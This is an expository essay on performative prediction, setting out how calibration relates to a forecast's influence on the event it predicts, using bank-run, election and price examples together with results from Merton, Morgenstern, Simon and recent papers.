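# Calibration and Influence: When a Forecast Changes What It Predicts

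## Forecasts, calibration and influence

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a one-in-five chance that a bank fails this year. Some forecasts change the events they predict. If a respected analyst announces that depositors will probably rush to withdraw their money from a certain bank, some depositors will hear this and go to withdraw theirs, others will see the queue and join it, and a bank with plenty of cash for an ordinary week may run out. A rain forecast leads people to take umbrellas but doesn't affect whether it rains.

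People who rely on forecasts usually want them to be calibrated, which means roughly that the things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time. A common claim is that a reliably calibrated forecaster cannot be influencing the events they forecast, because influence would make the forecasts less calibrated. Whether this is true depends largely on what "calibrated" and "influence" mean, and both are harder to define than they seem.

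### Calibration and accuracy

The *report*, *p*, is the probability that a forecaster announces. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for every value of *p* that the forecaster uses, the event happens on a share *p* of the occasions when the report is *p*. If the report is a 70% chance of rain on each of ten days and it rains on seven of them, the record fits perfectly. Six or eight wet days would not show poor calibration, which is a property of long records. Even when the chance of rain really is 70% every day, exactly seven of ten days are wet only about 27% of the time.

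Calibration is also a fairly undemanding property. Suppose two forecasters cover those ten days, seven of them wet. Ann reports 70% every day. Ben reports 100% on five days, all of which turn out wet, and 40% on the other five, two of which turn out wet. Both are calibrated, but Ben plainly knows more about the weather. His reports are more *accurate*, meaning closer to what happened.

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures this. It is the average, over the days, of the squared difference between report and outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. A lower score is better. Ann scores 0.21 and Ben 0.12. A third forecaster, Carla, reports 90% on each of the seven wet days and 10% on each of the three dry ones. She is not calibrated, because it rained every time she reported 90%, but her Brier score is 0.01, far better than Ann's or Ben's. So a forecaster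 can be very accurate despite being badly calibrated, and being calibrated is not enough to make a forecaster very informative.

If an event has probability *q* and a forecaster reports *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term reflects how unpredictable the event is. The first is zero when *p* = *q*, so a forecaster who wants a low score should report *q*. A reward with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. This reasoning assumes that the report doesn't affect *q*.

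### The response function

For the bank, *q* depends on the announced forecast. The *response function*, *f*(*p*), gives the event's probability once the forecaster has announced *p*. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the subject, likewise uses a function that maps each public prediction to the outcome it produces. The *baseline* is the event's probability if nobody announces a forecast. *Influence* is the causal effect of the report on the event, and it is absent when *f*(*p*) equals the baseline for every *p*.

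Both halves of that condition matter. A regulator's bulletin might unsettle depositors simply by appearing, whatever number it contains. Then *f* is constant, but its value differs from the probability if no bulletin had appeared, so the bulletin has influence. Influence is always on a particular event. A rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but it affects umbrella sales quite a lot. An event whose probability does not depend on the forecast is *forecast-invariant*.

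Suppose a bank has a baseline chance of 0.2 of suffering a run this month, and its depositors respond to forecasts so that a reported chance of *p* makes the actual chance *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Each ten percentage points the analyst adds to the reported chance then raises the actual chance by six points.

| Report *p* | Chance of a run after the announcement, *f*(*p*) | The report is |
|---|---|---|
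| 0 | 0.20 | too low |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | too low |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | correct |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | too high |
| 1 | 0.80 | too high |

If an analyst works out the bank's baseline chance of a run, 20%, and publishes it, the chance rises to 32% and the forecast is wrong. A *correct forecast* is one that still holds once it is public, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*. Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point* of *f*. Here *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which gives 0.4*p* = 0.2, so the only correct forecast is *p* = 0.5. This forecast is accurate even though publishing it raises the chance of a run from 20% to 50%.

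### Learning what the report was, and setting it

"The probability of a run, given a report of 60%" can mean two things. The first is the probability an onlooker should assign to a run on learning that the analyst reported 60%. This treats the report as *evidence* and is usually written P(run | report = 0.6). The second is the probability a run would have if someone set the report to 60%, whatever the analyst thought. This treats the report as an *intervention* and is written P(run | do(report = 0.6)), using notation from Judea Pearl's work on causation.

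A weather forecast can be excellent evidence about rain, but it has no effect on whether it rains. When a good forecaster reports a 90% chance of rain, a sensible person expects rain because the forecaster has looked at the radar. If a prankster breaks into the forecaster's website and changes the number to 90%, that doesn't make rain any more likely.

In human affairs, forecasts usually both reflect what the forecaster knows and influence the outcome. Suppose that half of all banks are weak, with response function 0.3 + 0.5*p, and half are strong, with 0.05 + 0.5*p. An analyst who can tell them apart announces the correct report for each, which is 0.6 for a weak bank and 0.1 for a strong one. An onlooker should then expect a run with probability 0.6 after a report of 0.6 and 0.1 after a report of 0.1, a difference of 50 percentage points. Now suppose the prankster publishes these reports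 about banks picked at random. A report of 0.6 produces a run with probability 0.6 if the bank is weak and 0.35 if it is strong, or 0.475 on average. A report of 0.1 produces a run with probability 0.225 on average, so the difference falls to 25 points. Half of the association between the analyst's reports and runs therefore comes from the analyst's knowledge, and half from the effect of the announcements.

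Calibration concerns the first kind of probability, and the response function concerns the second. The analyst's record would look the same if weak banks had a 60% chance of a run and strong banks a 10% chance no matter what anyone announced, so nobody could tell from the record alone whether the reports had any influence.

Sociologists have the same difficulty when they try to show that a belief created the facts that seem to support it. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, points out that many everyday beliefs merely follow the facts. Teachers, for example, expect good results from talented students, and the students get them. The surest way to tell whether a belief has an effect of its own is to manipulate it. In one design, experimenters pick students at random, persuade the teacher that they have unusual potential, and compare them with their classmates at the end of the year.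 In another, doctors give one group of patients a painkiller openly and a second group the same drug secretly through an intravenous drip. Any extra relief in the first group comes from belief. Such experiments probably understate the effect, Biggs adds, since people are hard to fool. In one caffeine study, a third of the people who took a placebo and were told it was a placebo believed they had taken caffeine.

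### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if it comes true because somebody made it, and *self-defeating* if it turns out false because somebody made it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes both kinds in hospitals. A prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A prediction that a discharged patient will soon be back can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. The economist Ludwig von Mises gives a business example of the self-defeating kind in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* (1962). If people hear in May that a boom will last until a crash in December, they will try to sell before December, so the boom ends early.

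"Comes true" is ambiguous for probabilities, because a report can raise the chance of an event and still be wrong. In the first bank example, a report of 0.3 raises the chance of a run from 0.2 to 0.38, so the report is too low. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe the same effect in lending. A bank's model assigns some customers a high risk of default, the bank charges them more interest, and the higher payments make default even more likely, so the model has underestimated the risk. Fybish and Susnjak describe almost the same case and call it a classic self-fulfilling prophecy. Both descriptions seem fair, since the customer may well default because of the prediction even though the predicted probability was too low.

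The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton, who used it more narrowly than most people do now. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defines it as a prophecy that begins as "a false definition of the situation" and leads to behaviour that makes it true. He illustrates this with a parable about a flourishing bank in 1932. A rumour of insolvency brings out a few worried depositors, their queue brings out more, and within two days the bank is finished. Merton insists that the bank was sound at the start. This mattered to him because the prophet then points to the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along. His main interest was racial prejudice. White unionists excluded Black workers from their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers, and the exclusion left many of them little other work than breaking strikes. As evidence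 that exclusion led to strikebreaking, Merton observes that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had admitted Black workers. That comes close to evidence from an intervention, though nobody ran it as an experiment.

Biggs thinks it is too strict to require that the belief be false at first, because sometimes no earlier fact could make it true or false. If police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say what would settle whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand. He instead requires that the belief be "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the causal order. British drivers keep left because they expect others to keep left, but they all know this, so he does not count it.

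Other writers drop the falsity condition. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as any prophecy that makes itself more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues divide predictions that affect their target into those that become inaccurate and those that are self-fulfilling, so any correct forecast that affects its target falls in the second group. Under the loosest usage, every fixed point counts as self-fulfilling.

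A small change to the bank example shows what that usage leaves out. Suppose the baseline is still 0.2, but *f*(*p*) = 0.08 + 0.6*p*. The only correct report is now the baseline, 0.2. Depositors would react to other numbers, but announcing this one doesn't change the chance of a run. The report is a fixed point, but it isn't a self-fulfilling prophecy on Merton's definition, because it was never false. Nor did announcing it make it correct. It seems best to call any report with *f*(*p*) = *p* a correct forecast, and to keep "self-fulfilling" for reports that are correct because they were announced.

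### Morgenstern, Merton and Popper

Twenty years before Merton's essay, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928) that forecasts of this kind were bound to fail. He wrote the book while at Harvard, and in it he criticized, among others, the Harvard Economic Service, which sold businessmen forecasts based on three curves, for speculation, business and money.

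Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, distinguishes several of Morgenstern's arguments against economic forecasting. Morgenstern argued that economic data were too scanty and varied for statistical inference, and that the mechanisms behind the business cycle were too irregular to yield more than loose laws. He also argued that consumers would anticipate a published prediction and that their reactions would make it false. Economic predictions differ in this respect from astronomical ones, which don't affect the stars. Only the argument about consumers' reactions concerns influence, since the other two apply equally to unpublished forecasts.

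*Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) quotes a blunt statement of the thesis, that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern illustrated it with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do while knowing that the other is doing the same. He saw this as an endless chain of conjecture and counter-conjecture, and thought that adding more people could only make it worse. The problem was serious for him because he also held that a forecast is worthless if it does not come true, as *Futures Past* (Lenel, Köster and Fritsche, 2020) reports.

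At least one forecaster reportedly acted on a similar worry. *Forecasting the Depression* (Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez, 1986) repeats a story that the Harvard professor W. L. Crum told a club of graduate students. According to the story, an assistant at the Harvard Economic Service saw signs of a sharp downturn in the charts in the summer of 1929, and Crum kept the finding out of the published report, partly because he feared that a gloomy forecast would itself do damage. Fair and colleagues re-examined the data and found only mild support for the story. The service had warned of some recession in April 1929 and softened its tone by September as the stock market rose.

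Morgenstern's argument shows that a forecaster who ignores the effect of a forecast will often miss, but not that every public forecast must. In the first bank example, an analyst could publish 0.2, see that the chance had become 0.32, publish that, and go on to 0.392 and 0.435. The revisions never end, as Morgenstern said, but they approach 0.5, and a published forecast of 0.5 would be correct. Economists proved in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists under quite general conditions.

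The philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect" in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. In the Greek story, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father, and the attempt to escape the prophecy leads to the killing. Popper's term applies whether the prediction helps cause the event or helps prevent it. Merton mentions the preventive influence only in a footnote, where he calls it the "suicidal prophecy".

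A forecast can influence an event only if someone who hears it can act on the event. Merton thought such influence was peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does nothing to its orbit. But forecasts can also affect natural systems. Fybish and Susnjak mention climate forecasts, which can shape policies that later alter the climate. Since 2020, machine learning researchers have studied the problem as *performative prediction*, meaning prediction that changes the distribution it predicts. Their examples include navigation services, which can send so many drivers down the fastest road that it stops being the fastest.

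## When calibration rules out influence, and when it does not

People who argue that a calibrated forecaster has no influence usually reason that if an analyst's forecasts changed the chance of a bank run, each forecast would go out of date as soon as it appeared, and the analyst would have to revise it. Since a calibrated analyst has nothing to revise, they conclude that the forecasts can't be changing that chance.

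The first step is wrong as stated. When *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, a forecast of 0.5 raises the chance of a run from the baseline of 0.2 to 0.5, so the forecast is still accurate after it has had its effect. But this counterexample doesn't settle whether calibration rules out influence, because "calibrated to its own outputs" can mean at least five things. Most of these meanings allow influence, and one requires as much influence as a forecaster could have.

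### The forecaster learns its own report

Suppose the analyst is about to publish *p* and considers what probability to assign to a run once the forecast is out. The analyst already knows everything that went into the forecast, so publishing it provides no new evidence about the bank. Publication can change the probability only by affecting what depositors do. The new probability is therefore *f*(*p*), and the analyst's opinion stays the same exactly when *f*(*p*) = *p*.

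If "calibrated" means that the report still holds once it is public, and "insensitive" means that the analyst's opinion doesn't change on learning of the report, then the claim is true, but only because the two conditions are the same equation. The claim doesn't rule out influence. An analyst who publishes 0.5 in the bank example has no reason to revise it, even though the forecast has just made a run far more likely. Similarly, someone leaning hard against a door is confident that it will stay shut, and reminding them that they are leaning on it doesn't make them less confident, because they had already taken that into account.

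The opinion that has to stay the same is the one the analyst reports. An analyst who hasn't decided what to publish, and thinks they are equally likely to publish 0.2 or 0.8, should put the chance of a run at 0.5, halfway between *f*(0.2) = 0.32 and *f*(0.8) = 0.68. When the analyst learns which number was published, their opinion changes to 0.32 or 0.68, and neither matches the published number.

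### Every report the forecaster makes is correct

Someone checking a forecaster's record usually wants to know whether each report was correct for the situation the forecaster faced. If every report was correct, the forecaster will be calibrated in the long run, because every event that received a report of *p* had a probability of *p*.

This does not limit the forecaster's influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models forecasts that pull an event's probability towards themselves, with the response *f*(*p*) = (1 − *α*)*c* + *αp*, where *c* is a fixed number and *α* measures the strength of the pull, from 0 for no effect to 1 for total control. The bank example has this form, with *c* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.6. Setting *f*(*p*) = *p* gives (1 − *α*)*p* = (1 − *α*)*c*, so for any *α* below 1 the only correct report is *c*. The analyst should therefore publish 0.5 whether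 depositors ignore forecasts or follow them almost completely, and nobody can infer the strength of the influence from the correct forecast.

A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. The same paper has a second model, for elections in which a near-certain prediction keeps the favourite's supporters at home. A report of *p* moves the candidate's chance towards 0.5 by a fraction 4(*p* − 0.5)² of the distance. If the candidate's chance would be 0.9 without a published forecast, publishing 0.9 cuts it to about 0.64, so that forecast is wrong. The correct forecast is about 0.78, but publishing it still lowers the candidate's chance by about twelve percentage points.

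### Any report would have been correct

Calling a forecaster "reliably calibrated" can suggest that it would have been right in the same situation whatever it had reported. This is a stronger claim than that it has made a run of correct reports.

A shopkeeper, Emil, posts a notice each Saturday giving the chance that he will open on Sunday. On Sunday morning he marks that share of a wheel "open", spins it, and opens only if it lands there. If he posts 10%, the chance that he opens is 10%, and in general *f*(*p*) = *p* for every *p*. His forecast is always correct, but only because the notice completely determines the chance that he opens.

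The claim was supposed to establish the opposite. Without influence, *f* is constant, so only one report in each situation can be correct. If even two different reports would be correct in the same situation, the report must influence the event, since the event's probability would have to differ between them. For example, changing a rain forecast makes it wrong, but a prankster could change Emil's notice without making it any less accurate.

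### The report is correct whether or not anyone announces it

Now suppose the analyst seals the forecast in an envelope instead of publishing it. A sealed forecast can't affect depositors, so it is correct only if it equals the baseline, *b*. A published forecast is correct only if *f*(*p*) = *p*. If the same forecast is correct whether sealed or published, then *p* = *b* and *f*(*b*) = *b*, so publishing it doesn't change the chance of a run.

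The model of forecasts that pull probabilities towards themselves comes closest to vindicating the claim, and may explain its appeal. In that model, *c* is the baseline, the event's probability before any forecast. If *α* is below 1, the baseline is the only correct report, and publishing it doesn't change the probability. Anyone who pictures all influence as a pull from the baseline towards the report will conclude that correct forecasts change nothing. But the bank example has the same response function, and its baseline is 0.2 instead of 0.5. A bulletin may unsettle depositors just by appearing, and then the correct forecast isn't the baseline.

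Even when a report passes both tests, the forecaster may be able to change the outcome considerably by publishing a different number. With *f*(*p*) = 0.08 + 0.6*p*, the correct report equals the baseline of 0.2, but publishing 0.7 would raise the chance of a run to 0.5.

The proof also applies to only one situation at a time. Suppose an analyst reports a 0.3 chance of a run at each of a thousand banks, and this matches each bank's baseline. At half of them, publication frightens depositors and raises the chance to 0.4. At the other half, it prompts the central bank to offer a loan, which lowers the chance to 0.2. About three hundred banks suffer runs whether or not the analyst publishes, so the record at 0.3 looks calibrated in either case, even though every announcement changed the chance of a run.

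Sorting the banks into the two groups would expose the effect. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses a definition of calibration that allows this sorting. Write *x* for the facts about a case, *p* for the probability the forecaster reports, and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A checker chooses a set of test functions *c*(*x*, *p*), and the forecaster passes if the average of *c*(*x*, *p*)(*y* − *p*) is close to zero for each of them. If the only test function is the constant 1, the check just compares the average report with the average outcome. If one function picks out banks that the central bank would rescue, errors elsewhere can no longer cancel the errors within that group. If the set contains every bounded function, the report has to match the probability for almost every combination of facts and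 report. Researchers have applied the same comparison to clinical prediction models, checking calibration before and after doctors start using them, and their conclusion also depends on how finely they sort the patients.

### A correct forecast always exists

A person might also call forecasting reliable if a correct forecast always exists, however people respond to it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove a theorem about reliability in this sense in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

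They start with a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities may affect which others. The graph doesn't specify how strong the effects are or whether they are positive or negative. A graph with an arrow from the forecast to the bank run is compatible with 0.2 + 0.6*p*, 0.08 + 0.6*p*, and any other response function. For an ordinary forecast, their theorem amounts to the equivalence of three conditions: a correct forecast exists in every model compatible with the graph, the event is forecast-invariant in every such model, and the graph contains no route of arrows from the forecast to the event.

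One direction is easy. If no route exists, the event has the same probability whatever the forecaster reports, and that probability is the correct report. For the other direction, suppose there is a route. Pick two different probabilities, say 0.2 and 0.7, and let the response be

*f*(*p*) = 0.2 if *p* = 0.7, and *f*(*p*) = 0.7 otherwise.

If a report of 0.7 makes the event's probability 0.2, and any other report makes it 0.7, then no report is correct. A model like this can be built on any graph that has a route from forecast to event. If the route has intermediate steps, such as newspapers and then depositors, the first step depends only on whether the report was 0.7, and each later step transmits that information. A graph can therefore guarantee that every compatible model has a correct forecast only if it has no route from forecast to event.

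The theorem also covers conditional forecasts, which give one probability for each action people might take in response. For these forecasts, the forecast must have no remaining connection with the event once the action is known. Boeken and colleagues show that this condition stays the same even if the guarantee covers only actions that have some chance of happening. It also stays the same if the forecaster first looks at facts about the case, such as a bank's accounts.

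So if "reliable" means that a correct forecast must exist whatever the response, reliability does rule out influence. Of the five versions of the claim, only this one is a theorem about influence in general. The theorem doesn't imply that a correct forecast of an event the forecaster influences is impossible, and Boeken and colleagues say explicitly that a correct forecast can exist without forecast-invariance. For example, there is a correct forecast for the bank with *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, although the same graph is also compatible with a bank for which there is none.

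The guarantee fails because of worst cases, and the proof uses a peculiar one, in which depositors react differently to forecasts of 0.7 and 0.699. An analyst could publish 0.699, the true chance would be 0.7, and no realistic record would reveal an error that small. If *f* is continuous, so that a tiny change in the report makes only a tiny change in the probability, an exactly correct forecast always exists. Continuity seems a reasonable assumption for large crowds, since depositors panic at different forecasts and their combined response is therefore fairly smooth.

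Some responses do jump, and the forecast can then be badly wrong. Boeken and colleagues give a stylized example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. Distancing always works, and without it there are always many cases. So *f*(*p*) is 1 for reports up to 0.5 and 0 for reports above it, and every report is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Calibration is much harder when one official acts on a single threshold than when a crowd responds. Perdomo points out that school counsellors often use a threshold too, giving extra attention to students whose scores fall below a fixed cut-off.

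Even here, a forecaster can be calibrated in a weaker sense by randomizing. Suppose the Covid forecaster tosses a coin each season and reports either 0.5 or 0.5001. Many cases always follow a report of 0.5 and never follow 0.5001. If the reports are rounded to the nearest per cent, the forecaster always says 50% and is calibrated, because about half the seasons have many cases. But anyone who sees the unrounded reports can predict the outcome perfectly.

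Perdomo proves that something like this is possible in general, even if *f* jumps and the forecaster doesn't know it in advance. Before each new report, the forecaster adds up past errors for each candidate value *p*, giving most weight to occasions when the facts were similar and the report was close to *p*. If outcomes were higher than reports on average even near *p* = 1, the forecaster reports 1. If they were lower on average even near *p* = 0, the forecaster reports 0. Otherwise there is a value in between at which the weighted errors cancel out, and the forecaster reports that. After *n* rounds, the forecaster keeps all the rules used so far and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining miscalibration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so four times as much data halves it.

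This doesn't contradict Boeken and colleagues' theorem, which requires each report to equal the probability it produces. Perdomo's method only has to pass a chosen set of tests, and in his worked example these can't distinguish reports that are very close together. The example also shows that such calibration can be worth little. The response is *p* + 0.01 for reports up to 0.5 and *p* − 0.01 above it, so no report is exactly correct. A forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every test that is continuous in *p*, with an expected Brier score of about 0.25. Reporting 0 every time would give a better score, 0.01. A forecaster paid for accuracy would therefore abandon the calibrated reports, which is a separate conflict between accuracy and influence.

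| What "calibrated" means | Condition | Does it rule out influence? |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's opinion doesn't change on learning the report | *f*(*p*) = *p* | No |
| Every report the forecaster makes is correct | *f*(*p*) = *p* in each situation that arises | No |
| Any report would have been correct | *f*(*p*) = *p* for every *p* | No, it requires total influence |
| The report is correct both sealed and announced | *p* = baseline and *f*(*p*) = *p* | It rules out any effect of that announcement, but not of others |
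| A correct report exists whatever the response | No causal route from forecast to event | Yes, but not if *f* must be continuous |

### What a record of reports and outcomes leaves open

People rarely know the response function. They have a list of reports and outcomes, and they want to know whether the forecaster had any effect. They couldn't tell from the record of the weak and strong banks, and they can't tell from a record at the extremes either.

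Dora forecasts rain in a town where the chance of rain is 30% on half the days and 80% on the other half, and she always knows which. Emil tosses a coin to decide whether to post 30% or 80%, and then spins his wheel. In both records, 15% of entries are a report of 30% followed by the event, 35% are a report of 30% without the event, 40% are a report of 80% followed by the event, and 10% are a report of 80% without it. The records have the same statistics even though Dora has no influence and Emil has total influence. Collecting more entries would not help distinguish the two, and neither would any other measure of accuracy, because every such measure uses only reports and outcomes.

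Perdomo makes the same point about forecasters who shape events and remain calibrated. The outcomes look as if they were drawn from the forecaster's probabilities, so someone studying the data might conclude that the forecaster has no effect and is "just a great predictor".

Emil and Dora differ in how they choose their reports. Emil's reports are interventions because he chooses them by coin toss, while Dora's follow the weather and so are only evidence about it. To find out whether a forecaster has influence, we need to know what the reports depended on.

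### Data that can reveal influence

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies what an investigator can learn from records that include the facts of each case as well as the prediction and outcome. The paper calls the effect of predictions *identifiable* if the data and the investigator's assumptions leave only one possible account of it. More exactly, any two accounts that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the combinations of facts and predictions in the data must also agree on all other combinations.

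Recording the facts is not enough to identify a prediction's effect, because most predictive models are deterministic, so the same facts always produce the same prediction. Suppose an analyst always reports 0.6 for weak banks, and 60% of them suffer runs. This fits both a constant run probability of 0.6 and the response 0.3 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the reported probability. If a weak bank received a report of 0.1, its run probability would be 0.6 under the first and 0.35 under the second, but no weak bank ever receives that report. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that with deterministic predictions, and without further assumptions, the effect is not identifiable.

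The most direct remedy is to add some randomness to the predictions, so that similar cases sometimes receive different ones. Some organizations already do this for other reasons, for example by adding random noise to published figures to protect people's privacy. The investigator can estimate the whole response function if the noise can produce any prediction for any case, but only the response to slight shifts if the noise moves predictions slightly.

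Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, take this to its limit by assigning predictions entirely at random before anyone has built a model. Each case receives a prediction of 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin, and a standard statistical test compares the outcomes in the two groups. They also estimate how many cases the test needs. If the event has probability *a* after one prediction and *b* after the other, then at the usual 5% significance level each group needs about

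*N* = 3.841 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²].

The same formula works for any two reports. For a population half of weak banks and half of strong ones, random reports of 0.6 and 0.1 led to runs with probabilities 0.475 and 0.225, which gives *N* = 28. If the probabilities were 0.31 and 0.30, each group would need about 16,000 banks. These figures are somewhat low, because the formula makes the expected difference only just significant. An experiment of that size would miss a real effect about half the time, and detecting it four times in five would take roughly twice as many cases.

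For any given number of cases, some effects are too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these *regions of indistinguishability*, and in their simulations such regions remained even with 10,000 cases per group. The simplest form of the test also assumes that predictions have the same effect on everyone. It would miss the effect on the thousand banks, where publication raised the risk in half the cases and lowered it in the rest. The test compares one prediction with another, so it also can't detect the effect of a bulletin that frightens depositors whatever number it contains. Detecting that effect would require a third group with no forecast.

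Random predictions can also do harm, so nobody would publish made-up forecasts of bank runs as an experiment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulations make it hard for lenders to assign interest rates at random, so they look for situations in which deterministic predictions are enough.

One such situation arises when the predictive model is more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose that a borrower's chance of default is 0.1*x* + 0.6*p*, where *x* is debt and *p* is the lender's prediction. The lender's model is curved, with *p* = 0.2*x* + 0.5*x*². In the data, the chance of default is then 0.22*x* + 0.3*x*². If the investigator assumes that debt itself acts along a straight line, the *x*² term must come from the prediction, and dividing 0.3 by 0.5 recovers the prediction's true effect, 0.6. The result relies heavily on that assumption. If predictions had no effect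 and debt acted along the curve 0.22*x* + 0.3*x*², the data would be the same.

The other situation, more familiar to economists, arises when a model only sorts people into "high risk" and "low risk". Two people with almost identical facts can then fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. People's other characteristics change gradually across the cut-off, so a sudden jump in outcomes there is probably an effect of the label. This shows what the label does to people near the cut-off. Extending the result to everyone else requires the further assumption that the label's effect doesn't depend on the facts.

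Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried all three approaches on US census data about income, simulating the effects of prediction so that they knew the right answer. They trained a second model on 200,000 records to predict outcomes from the facts and the earlier predictions, then tested it on data produced under a different predictor. When the earlier predictions were a deterministic straight-line function of the facts, the second model attributed the outcomes entirely to those predictions and did worse than a model that ignored them. When the researchers added even a little noise, used a curved function, or rounded the predictions, the second model did about as well as one trained directly on the new data. The experiment confirms that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but the researchers built those assumptions into the simulation, so it isn't evidence that the assumptions hold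 for real lenders or schools.

All of these methods require a record of the predictions, which public datasets seldom include. It also helps to know what people did in response. If predictions affect outcomes only through some decision, such as whether a student gets a tutor, randomness in that decision can reveal the effect even when the predictions are deterministic. Wisconsin's education department ran a dropout warning system from 2012 to 2023 that gave schools a risk score for every student in grades six to nine. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department maintained that the scores could lead to interventions that keep students in school, but nobody systematically recorded which interventions followed. Such a record would have made it far easier to check whether the scores helped students.

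How accurate a forecaster looks also depends on whose outcomes the data describe. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider predictions that affect both a sample, such as the current users of an app, and a wider population, such as everyone who might use it. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted while the population does the opposite, so the forecaster looks accurate in the data available for checking. They also find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

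Forecasts like Merton's rumour of insolvency are harder still. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that each prediction affects only the person it is about, which is plausible for a private credit score. But a public forecast that one bank will fail can frighten depositors at every other bank in town. Those banks then no longer show what would have happened without the forecast, so comparing banks with high and low reports may miss much of its effect.

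## Forecasts that come true because they are made

Two 1954 papers proved that a public forecast can be correct despite its effects. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) considered price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and the economist Herbert Simon considered election polls.

### Forecasting a price

Grunberg and Modigliani studied the market for an ordinary commodity, in which suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect. To illustrate their argument, suppose the price of wheat at harvest, in dollars a bushel, is 12 − 0.5*E*, where *E* is the price farmers expected when they planted. When farmers expect a higher price, they plant more, and the bigger crop sells for less.

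Without a forecast, farmers expect last year's price of $10, and the harvest price is $7. A forecaster who works this out and publishes $7 will be wrong, because farmers who believe the forecast plant less and the price rises to $8.50. But a published forecast of $8 is correct, since 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 8.

Economists call $7 the correct *private* prediction and $8 the correct *public* one. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that Grunberg and Modigliani proved a correct public prediction exists if the price stays within bounds and varies continuously with the prediction. They concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making the private prediction. A forecaster who understands a market well enough to know what would happen without a forecast should usually be able to allow for the forecast's effect too.

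For probabilities, the proof is short. A probability can't be below 0 or above 1, so *f*(0) is at least 0 and *f*(1) is at most 1. The graph of *f* therefore starts on or above the diagonal line where *f*(*p*) = *p*, and ends on or below it. If *f* is continuous, its graph has no gaps, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Any report *p* where they meet is correct.

### Forecasting an election

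Simon's paper concerns *bandwagon* voters, who move towards the candidate who is ahead in the polls, and *underdog* voters, who move towards the one who is behind.

Suppose 48% of voters are firm supporters of Alice, 42% are firm supporters of Bob, and the other 10% are bandwagon voters. Each bandwagon voter has a threshold and votes for Alice if the forecast of her share exceeds it. These thresholds range evenly from 40% to 60%. If the forecast share is *x*, between 0.4 and 0.6, Alice's actual share is

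0.48 + 0.1 × (*x* − 0.4)/0.2 = 0.28 + 0.5*x*.

If nobody publishes a forecast, the bandwagon voters split evenly and Alice gets 53%. If a pollster publishes 53%, she gets 54.5%. The correct forecast is 56%, because publishing it leads four-fifths of the bandwagon voters to support her, which gives her 56% of the vote.

If the same 10% are instead underdog voters, who vote for Alice if the forecast is *below* their threshold, her share becomes 0.78 − 0.5*x*. Publishing 53% now gives her 51.5%, and the correct forecast is 52%. If half of the 10% are bandwagon voters and half are underdog voters, the forecast still changes how individuals vote, but the two effects cancel and Alice gets 53% whatever forecast between 40% and 60% the pollster publishes.

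With three or more candidates, a forecast is a list of shares that add up to one, so the proof can no longer rely on a curve crossing a diagonal line. Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. The possible forecasts for three candidates form a solid triangle, with one corner for each candidate getting every vote. Brouwer's theorem implies that any continuous rule that takes each point of the triangle to a point in the triangle leaves at least one point where it was. If the rule takes each forecast to the result it produces, that point is a correct forecast. The same holds for any finite number of outcomes.

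### Evidence on polls and votes

It is hard to tell how much real voters react to forecasts, because people tend to expect their own favourite to win. Bartels (1985), in *Expectations and Preferences in Presidential Nominating Campaigns*, used pre-convention surveys from the 1980 American campaign to estimate how much voters' expectations about the nomination affected their preferences. He found that bandwagons were important, but also that voters strongly projected their preferences onto their expectations. A simple correlation between expecting a candidate to win and supporting her therefore combines both effects.

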